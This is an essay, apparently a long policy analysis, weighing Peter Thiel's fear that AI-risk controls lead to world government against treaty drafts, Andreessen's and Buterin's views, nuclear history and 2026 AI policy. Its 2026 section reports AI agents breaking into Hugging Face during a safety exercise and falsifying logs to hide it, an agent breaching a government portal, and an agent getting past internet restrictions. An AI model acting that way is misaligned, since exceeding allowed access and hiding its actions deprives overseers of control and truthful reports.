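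Cheaper chips would also widen the monitoring needed. Better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous, while cheaper chips let more people afford a cluster of any given size. If both trends continued for long enough, superintelligence would become a danger like easy nukes. Inspecting a few data centres would no longer be enough, and the only way left to stop everyone might be to monitor what they did on their own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

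They restrict research for this reason. If nobody improves the algorithms or the chips, the monitoring can stay narrow. But the treaty then protects ordinary computer users by limiting what scientists may study and publish. About 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies, and about 70,000 attend the main conferences. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could keep track of the 5,000 fairly easily, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech.

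Thiel is therefore wrong about what an AI treaty would need to monitor at first, but he could be right about a treaty that lasted for decades, especially if the research ban failed. This is a better argument for him than the one he makes, because it identifies what would turn limited inspections into general surveillance. It also gives his opponents a reason to act early, while limited inspections are still enough.

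### Arms control and the spread of software

Supporters of a treaty reply to Thiel that sovereign states have often accepted intrusive limits on their weapons. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras to help monitor nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on these arrangements, which show that even bitter rivals can verify one another's promises without merging into one government.

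Critics answer that software spreads much more easily than enriched uranium. Anyone who has an AI model can copy it at almost no cost. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the draft's main training limit. Many were open-weight models, whose developers had published the trained parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to run. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot stop people from using these models, and try only to prevent large improvements to them.

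The supporters' best response is that chips are physical objects, which inspectors can count and nobody can copy by downloading. Chips are to AI roughly what enriched uranium is to bombs. Controlling them works well against the training of new models, but it would not help much if somebody published a model that was already dangerous, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

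The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a less demanding goal. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty, and most people still regard it as a success. Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so their treaty would have to prevent every one. This is why they want it to grant the power to attack countries that do not sign, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not.

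The draft treaty also assumes that existing models are safe to use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models did not seem capable enough to help much in building a superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have improved considerably since then. If governments signed the treaty after AI could do much of the research needed to build one, inspectors would also have to check what people asked models to do, which is much closer to the monitoring Thiel describes.

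## The case for keeping technology and power dispersed

Thiel wants to avoid both the catastrophe and the world state, but he says little about how. Several writers have tried to fill this gap by arguing that technology should keep advancing while no single government or company controls it. They disagree about what would stop control from concentrating. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape, trusts competition between businesses. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to favour technologies better for protection than for attack. Others rely on many separate societies and institutions.

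Cannon makes the general case in religious terms. He accepts Thiel's warning about a false saviour who offers "peace and safety", but he thinks people may also give up their freedom for spectacular progress. AI could help people resist central power or help the centre overcome them, so he rejects both "indiscriminate acceleration" and too much caution. He wants people to steer technology deliberately towards decentralisation, and he has recommended blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls, as a defence against centralised currency. He does not say who should do the steering, or how they could do it without acquiring central power themselves, whereas Andreessen thinks nobody needs to steer.

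### Andreessen and the effective accelerationists

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, because populations are starting to shrink and natural resources are limited. He takes his argument for markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among too many people for any planner to collect. Andreessen adds that a company that treats its customers badly will lose them, and concludes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." He also credits markets with giving people a better occupation than raising armies and starting religions. If he is right, free competition both produces wealth and prevents tyranny.

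Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the slogans of what he sees as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder". His enemies include central planning and the "Universal and Homogeneous State", the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's term for a final world order, so he opposes much the same state as Thiel does. He denies that his philosophy is political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto is certainly political, since it names socialism and "statism" as enemies.

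The first two names on Andreessen's list of "patron saints" are the online pseudonyms of leading effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want to speed up technological progress, including AI, as much as possible. One of the two, "Beff Jezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computer-hardware start-up. Verdon and his allies argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, and in their early statements they disclaimed any special loyalty to biological life. Andreessen, by contrast, insists that the machines work for us. This difference matters because someone who does not mind whether people or machines inherit the future has little reason to regard runaway technology as a failure.

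Markets also do little to protect people who are not customers. A buyer can punish the maker of a bad product, but the victims of an engineered virus never bought anything from its maker. Buterin (2023) replies to Andreessen in *My techno-optimism*, sharing his enthusiasm for technology but denying that profit alone will direct it well. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after public concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund research for decades. Both successes took deliberate choices, though neither required a world government.

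### Andreessen's account of the 2024 meetings

Andreessen says he has seen officials try to centralise AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports what he told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings in May 2024 that he called "absolutely horrifying". He left believing that the government meant to let only a couple of cooperative companies thrive, and he said officials told him not to fund AI start-ups. Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI* transcribes an interview with Joe Rogan in which he spoke of "full government control" over a small number of large companies. Mind Matters quotes another version, in which very senior White House staff mentioned "two or three large companies". Andreessen told Weiss that when he asked how anyone could ban mathematics and code, the officials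 replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

If this is accurate, at least some officials wanted to do within one country what Thiel expects frightened people to do worldwide. But the account depends on one side's memory of private meetings. Weiss later asked Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, about the alleged plan. According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he replied, "I don't think it's true." He said he had met the administration alongside other companies and never heard such a plan, and he doubted the administration was competent enough to carry one out. Both men had interests at stake, since Andreessen invests in start-ups and Altman's company would probably have been one of the few protected.

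The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, which introduces the Weiss interview, says that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump and was a small early investor in The Free Press itself. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* questions whether concern for small companies explains his politics, since he has long sat on Meta's board. MRC Free Speech America (2026), however, reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks endorsed Andreessen's story in March 2026, while criticising Anthropic, which he said had hired the officials responsible. Sacks had not worked for Biden, so his endorsement is weak evidence for the story.

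The public record does not suggest a settled plan. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but not to obtain a licence. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Someone in the White House may still have wanted to go much further, and an investor who heard a senior official say so had good reason to be alarmed.

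### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his position d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others). In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that defence and freedom go together. Where attack is easy, people either live under a constant threat of catastrophe or accept a protector, who may stay in charge permanently. This is close to Thiel's account of the Antichrist, but Thiel warns people not to trust the protector, while Buterin wants to reduce their need for one.

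Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it leave much of its power to cantons and referendums. He contrasts it with the open steppes of Eurasia. The comparison is suggestive, but Afghanistan's mountains have not made it liberal, and the flat Netherlands was for centuries one of the freest countries in Europe. As Buterin acknowledges, difficult terrain protects whoever is already there, including local strongmen.

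He sorts defensive technologies into four categories. Two concern the physical world, one at large scale and one at small scale. The other two concern information, and he separates them by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. They can agree about somebody who breaks into a bank account, but often not about somebody who posts a disputed claim.

| Category | Some of Buterin's examples | Central control it could make less necessary |
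|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Satellite internet, and equipment that lets people live without long supply chains | Emergency rationing |
| Biological defence | Clean indoor air, cheap tests, and vaccines that local laboratories can make | Lockdowns and compulsory vaccination |
| Cyber defence | Secure operating systems, and proofs of citizenship that do not reveal the citizen's name | Surveillance to catch hackers |
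| Information defence | Prediction markets, and fact-checks that appear when users from across the political spectrum approve them | Censorship |

Some technologies do not fit clearly on either side. A program that finds flaws in software helps its owner to repair them and an intruder to exploit them. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra is the first model the company has placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Giving everyone the full capability would also give it to attackers, while restricting it to large institutions would leave small ones exposed and dependent on others for protection. Buterin accepts that his categories blur at the edges and says the same is true of "freedom". That is a fair defence of the principle, but advanced AI is one of the unclear cases,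 so the principle gives little guidance on the technology people most want it to address.

Defensive technology also needs somebody to pay for it. A company that publishes a vaccine recipe for anyone to copy cannot easily charge for it. Buterin has given money to such projects through Balvi, a fund that insists on open-source work, and he has promoted a method called quadratic funding. A project receives

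total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's donation, and a central pot pays the difference between this total and what people gave. A hundred people who give $1 each secure $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 secures only $100. The formula lets broad support count for more than wealth without a committee choosing the winners. Buterin concedes that it tends to become a popularity contest, which is a problem for defences that nobody notices until they fail.

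### Clean air compared with mass surveillance

Suppose a government fears that somebody will release an engineered virus. It could watch everyone, as in Bostrom's panopticon, or it could make buildings much harder for the virus to spread in. A standard model of airborne infection gives the chance that a person in a shared room catches the disease as

P = 1 − e^(−D/Q)

Here Q is the flow of clean air, and D depends on how much virus infectious people breathe out and how long everyone stays. Doubling the clean air cuts a 10 per cent risk to about 5 per cent, but a 90 per cent risk only to about 68 per cent. Filters therefore help much less in long meetings or against an extremely infectious disease.

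Halving transmission may still be enough to stop an epidemic if people take some other precautions. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends with the help of 60 per cent of people, who wear masks when a portable tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, clean air halves this to 1.5, and those who cooperate pass on 80 per cent less virus. Each case then leads to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78 new ones, and after ten rounds of infection 1,000 cases shrink to about 80. Without the clean air, each case leads to 1.56 new ones, and the same 1,000 grow to about 85,000.

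Clean air also protects people even if nobody can discover who released the virus. A record of everybody's movements and meetings would help to trace infections, but it would also identify a journalist's sources and the organisers of a protest. Air filters create no such record, so nobody can use them to find dissidents. The portable testers in Buterin's story do collect data, and he relies on cryptography to stop anyone from using it for other purposes.

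Surveillance might catch a terrorist before he releases a virus, but an air filter cannot. Filters also do nothing against diseases that spread through food or against Bostrom's "easy nukes". Buterin compares clean air to the clean water that defeated cholera in the nineteenth century. In London, clean water depended on sewers that a public board built with taxpayers' money. A government would probably have to pay for many of the filters too, or require landlords to install them. But a city council could do either, so clean air is a good answer to Thiel's claim that nobody will leave an absolute danger to a place like Palo Alto.

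### Many societies and resilient institutions

Hanson, the economist who doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, has a different reason to fear world government. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a 2018 post on his blog, he compares humanity to a person whose mood changes every month and who will die if it ever turns suicidal. To live to 83, that person has to get through about a thousand months without once becoming suicidal. Separate governments offer some protection, because a disastrous idea can take hold in one country while others reject it. More recently, he has argued that cultures improve partly because the less successful ones decline or copy their rivals, and that a single world culture can drift into harmful habits with nothing to correct it.

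The strength of this argument depends on whether mistakes stay local. Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance per century of making a ruinous mistake. A world government then has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years without one. If the world has ten independent countries and a mistake ruins only the country that makes it, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is one in ten billion. But if any country's mistake can ruin everyone, the chance of ruin is about 65 per cent per century, compared with 10 per cent under a world government. Hanson's argument is therefore convincing about bad economic policy but much less so about engineered viruses. Countries also copy one another's mistakes, so the one-in-ten-billion figure is too optimistic.

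Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend pluralism because they think AI is less extraordinary than the other side believes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because businesses had to reorganise around them. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace and people to remain in control of it. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful AI. They think such limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few suppliers, so that a flaw in one model could affect thousands of services.

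They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. An AI model cannot tell whether a persuasive email is for a sales campaign or a fraud, since the text may be identical. An email provider can see that an unknown sender has sent it to a million people with a link to a fake bank website, so it is better placed to stop the fraud, and its defence works whichever model wrote the message.

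Resilience is attractive partly because it is useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. But slow adoption, which reassures Narayanan and Kapoor, could weaken the defence they recommend. A hospital may need years to approve and install new security software, while a criminal can use a new AI model on the day it comes out. Their argument also depends on society surviving its early failures and learning from them, as it did with phishing. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it could do so with a superintelligence.

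### If attack outruns defence

Dispersing technology also disperses the means of mass harm, an objection Buterin takes seriously. The criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling came from people who worry about AI safety. They argued that d/acc might work over half a century, but that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, before anyone had built the defences.

In the 2025 essay, Buterin responds with two policies. The milder one is legal liability. He would mainly hold the users of an AI system responsible for damage it causes, because they decide what to do with it, and would extend some liability to the companies that supply and develop it. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory that might have to pay for damage done with its DNA-making machine would have a strong reason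 to secure it. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Buterin also admits that it would not apply to armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

The other policy is a "soft pause", which Buterin would support only if he were convinced that liability was not enough. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, and would use it if a nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer hardware, would contain a component that stopped them from working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every such chip in the world, so the bodies could not shut down some users' chips and leave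 others running.

Buterin's proposal is narrower than the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which lets inspectors approve or forbid particular projects. The three bodies could not favour one company, censor a researcher or read anybody's messages. But any one of them could switch off most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and might demand something in return for its signature. A government that made its own chips could also leave the component out. The proposal still creates a central authority, though a small one that is hard to abuse, and Buterin would have to persuade Thiel's followers that nobody would enlarge it.

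The pause would not last long. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, about two years of progress would make up for a 90 per cent cut in available computing power, and about four years would make up for a 99 per cent cut. A shortage of chips would probably slow research on algorithms too, though. Buterin expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do today, so he regards both policies as ways to gain time for building defences.

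Buterin is more hopeful than many of his critics about what people could build in that time. In July 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, an AI kills humanity with engineered diseases. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the attacker enormous abilities but leaves everyone else with roughly today's medicine and security. In a world where AI could design such diseases, other AI systems would presumably have helped people to detect and block them. This is plausible if the defenders have AI of similar quality and enough warning. It fails if one system gets far ahead, or if filters take far longer to install than the disease takes to design.

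He also doesn't think defence alone would keep people in charge of a world full of superintelligent machines. His long-term hope, which is close to Kurzweil's, is that people will merge with AI, beginning with tools that respond to them constantly and moving on to devices that connect brains to computers.

### Whether competition keeps power dispersed

Andreessen's career gives mixed support to his claim that markets prevent monopolies. Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s until Microsoft began giving its own browser away with Windows. In 2001 an appeals court ruled that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly in operating systems. Google's browser eventually displaced Microsoft's, as Andreessen's theory would predict, but in 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally protected a monopoly in online search. Competition took many years to replace one dominant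 company with another. That pace may be good enough for web browsers, but it would be less comforting if a dominant AI company could use those years to seize power.

Buterin doubts that a balance between many AI systems would last without deliberate effort. For years, the people who run Ethereum have tried to stop any one program from controlling most of the network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from more than 70 per cent to less than 45 per cent only because people campaigned for the alternatives. Buterin fears that superintelligent AI would be harder to balance, since the strongest system could improve itself and pull ahead.

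Whether a leading company would pull ahead depends on how much its existing capability speeds up further progress. Suppose each company's capability x grows according to dx/dt = kxᵖ. If p is less than 1, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. If p equals 1, a company that is 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. If p is greater than 1, the gap widens, and with p = 2 the leader's capability becomes infinite when a rival that started 10 per cent behind has reached only ten times its original level. Real companies' capabilities will not become infinite, and companies copy one another's ideas and hire one another's staff, which narrows the gap. But anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has reason to doubt that competition will disperse power. Andreessen cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff", but he does not address this problem.

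Andreessen worries more that regulation will create the monopoly. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast that Fortune (2023) quotes, arguing that only they can afford the lawyers and former officials needed to comply with complicated rules. This happens in many industries, and it is a good argument against requiring a licence for every AI developer. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest models. Altman told Weiss that safety rules should affect only OpenAI and a handful of others. Buterin likewise did not think that SB 1047, a California bill, threatened open-source developers. The bill would have required safety measures for models costing more than $100 million to train, and he objected that this threshold would soon be out of date, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million. Lawmakers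 could lower the threshold to catch cheaper models, but that would burden the small companies that Andreessen wants to protect.

In 2023, Buterin ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather let one body have advanced AI ten years early or delay it for everyone by ten years. He varied the monopolist and the website. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. The samples were small and consisted of people who follow Buterin's circle, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion. They do suggest that some people with libertarian sympathies fear concentrated power enough to accept a ban, a position that Andreessen's manifesto does not allow for.

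Andreessen's view of politics also fits badly with his view of markets. He told Weiss that "Every society in history has been an oligarchy", because small elites can organise and large majorities cannot. If so, a few AI companies and their investors should find it easier to organise than their millions of customers. When Weiss asked whether he was a turncoat or had joined a new oligarchy, he answered, "Both." Replacing one elite with another leaves power concentrated, even if the new elite rules better.

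The administration he supported has since developed a close relationship with the leading companies. In July, Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI had changed its plans during discussions with Trump's officials before a release, though Altman did not say what the changes were. In September, according to Axios, Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". Such reviews may well make the models safer, but officials and a large company can now agree privately on what the company will release, without a law setting out what the government may ask for. A published rule would at least let a smaller competitor see the terms and challenge them in court.

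## Has fear of dangerous technology led to centralised control?

People have known since 1945 that their weapons could destroy civilisation. If Thiel is right about how people respond to such knowledge, national governments should have lost some authority to a body above them by now. Nuclear weapons are the best test because the fear was intense and well founded, and because the American government itself proposed handing the technology to an international body.

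### The plan to give atomic energy to one authority

In March 1946, Einstein, Oppenheimer and other scientists published *One World or None*, a bestselling book of essays with the same title as the film Thiel quotes. That month the US Department of State published its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), whose foreword calls it "a place to begin". It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who led its consultants. Oppenheimer was one of the consultants and played a large part in designing the plan.

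The consultants considered banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. They decided this would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make fuel for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its managers intended. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their conclusion that a ban could not rely only on "inspection and similar police-like methods".

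The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive isotopes for hospitals. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with it. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report, the authority also had to do research, because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

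This is probably the closest a major government has come to proposing what Thiel fears. But the consultants wanted a monopoly on uranium partly because it would make mass policing unnecessary, whereas Thiel assumes a world authority would need to watch everyone. The Authority's powers would also have been limited to atomic energy.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch toughened the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the atomic rules, and that the United States should keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and discuss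 controls afterwards. A UN commission approved Baruch's version in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Historians still argue about whether Baruch's changes ruined the plan, but it probably had little chance in any form. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and under the plan he would have had to stop it and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans were also acting in their own interest. In his covering letter to the report, Acheson (1946) recalls that his committee's task was to study safeguards to protect the American government. On 1 July, about two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded another atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

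The episode fits badly with Thiel's claim that anti-communism was the katechon. In 1946 an anti-communist government proposed the world authority, and Stalin blocked it.

Fear did centralise control within the United States. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, while diplomats were still discussing Baruch's proposal for an international monopoly, which was never adopted. The act gave a new federal commission ownership of the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. It also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs.

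### What governments gave up and what they kept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, came from a proposal by President Eisenhower to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons, but the agency does not own uranium mines or run power stations.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave international inspectors more to do. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep theirs, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

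| | The American proposals of 1946 | The system since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who owns uranium and the plants that process it** | An international authority controls them | Governments and companies own them |
| **Who may have nuclear weapons** | Eventually nobody | Five countries under the treaty; four others have them outside it |
| **What inspectors look for** | Any mining or production outside the authority | Diversion of material, and undeclared work where a country lets them look for it |
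| **Who punishes a violator** | The United Nations, with no veto | The Security Council, where five countries have a veto |

Most governments gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, the most powerful available. Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. American alliances are part of the reason, because a country that expects the United States to defend it has less need of its own bomb. The governments that most needed restraining kept their weapons and their Security Council vetoes. The IAEA has no power to attack anyone, so Israel and the United States acted on their own authority when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

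Pope Benedict's defenders can cite the IAEA as an international body that gained powers after an emergency and stayed within them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 130 countries have each chosen to accept it. In nearly seventy years the agency has not tried to govern anybody. Thiel could reply that its members kept it too weak to try, so it does not show how a strong authority would behave.

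International control of biological weapons is weaker still. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but provides no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system to check compliance, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. A handful of staff now support the convention. Engineered viruses are high on Thiel's list of frightening technologies, so the weakness of these controls suggests that fear does not reliably lead to central control.

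### Testing the claim about "peace and safetyism"

Thiel's evidence for fifty years of "peace and safetyism" was that other countries defer to American regulators. If they do, fear could have slowed technology everywhere without any country signing away its sovereignty, so formal treaties may be the wrong place to look for centralised control.

The history of drug regulation gives him limited support. A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and dozens of countries allowed it while an American official, Frances Kelsey, held up its approval in the United States. The drug caused thousands of birth defects. In response, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked, and for years afterwards many drugs reached British patients before American ones. This "drug lag", as doctors called it, was possible only because Britain did not wait for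 American approval. Britain also authorised AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine in December 2020, and people around the world received billions of doses although the American regulator never approved it.

Smaller countries often rely on larger ones when approving drugs. Since 1992 Argentina has offered an easier route to market for drugs already on sale in certain rich countries, including the United States. This is close to what Thiel describes, but Argentina's list of countries also includes Japan and several European countries, and its government can change the list at any time.

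The evidence for worldwide deference on nuclear power is weaker. China had three power reactors in 2000 and nearly sixty by 2025, with about thirty more under construction. The International Energy Agency reported in January 2025 that construction had begun on 52 reactors worldwide since 2017, 25 of them of Chinese design and 23 of Russian design. Russia is building reactors in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India, and none of those countries needs permission from the American regulator. South Korea does need American consent to export reactors that contain American technology, and it obtained that consent for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024.

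Argentina is a poor example for Thiel to use, because it has designed a small reactor and begun to build it. Engineers at its atomic energy commission presented the design, called CAREM, in 1984. The Argentine regulator licensed a prototype of about 32 megawatts, and construction began near Buenos Aires in 2014. A contractor stopped work in 2019 over late payments. President Javier Milei's government later cut the budget and turned to a different design before the prototype was finished. Lack of money seems to explain these delays much better than distrust of the regulator. The Argentine company INVAP has also sold a research reactor to Australia, which opened it in 2007. Argentina has not yet had a full-sized power station of its own design to sell, but Thiel may still be right that a foreign customer would hesitate to buy one without American approval.

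Regulation can slow technology even when each country regulates for itself. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching the American market. Nuclear construction in the United States became slower and more expensive in the 1970s as safety rules multiplied. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. But a 2020 study by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that falling productivity on building sites had also contributed heavily to rising American nuclear costs. South Korea, under its own regulator, brought its costs down over several decades by repeatedly building similar reactors.

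The drug industry's difficulties also began before the 1962 law. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. The causes they listed included cautious regulators and the need for new drugs to improve on old ones, which are still available and often cheap.

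The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb offer a more general explanation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple equation:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues' best example is the computer chip. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year. Across the American economy, they estimate that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

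Computer chips are a difficult case for Thiel's argument because he has long said that computing advanced quickly while heavily regulated fields such as energy and transport stagnated. Fear did little to restrain chip design, yet it still took more and more researchers to keep up the pace. Bloom and colleagues do not show that regulation is harmless, and their figure for the whole economy depends on difficult judgements about how to count researchers and ideas. Both explanations could be true, with regulation more important for nuclear power and harder problems more important for chips. But China multiplied its reactors almost twentyfold during the fifty years of submission Thiel describes, so the countries that stopped building them were following their own policies.

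### Alarm about AI in 2026

Governments had new reasons to fear AI in 2026. In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, industry coordination and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

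The companies restrained themselves before any government ordered them to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. In September it suspended further training of its most capable models after one of its agents got past restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that fear can slow a technology without a central authority, a possibility Thiel's mechanism leaves out. But nobody outside the companies could enforce the pauses, and a competitor could continue training.

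The US government relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an executive order allowing it to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that he had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it might weaken America's technological lead. The White House kept the details of the review confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them and objected to a secret process that gave the government priority access to new models. This secrecy should trouble someone worried about the seizure route more than the review itself.

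The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice-President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

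Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by that date. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company that missed one would apparently break no law.

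The European Union went further on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the best example from 2026 for Thiel's argument, because an authority above 27 national governments can now fine American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. But European governments had been pooling their power over trade since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company can avoid the rules by leaving the European market. In July, while alarm about AI was rising, the EU also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later.

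### The talks between Washington and Beijing

A world authority over AI would need at least the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues recognise in their draft treaty. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting would take place by November. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue".

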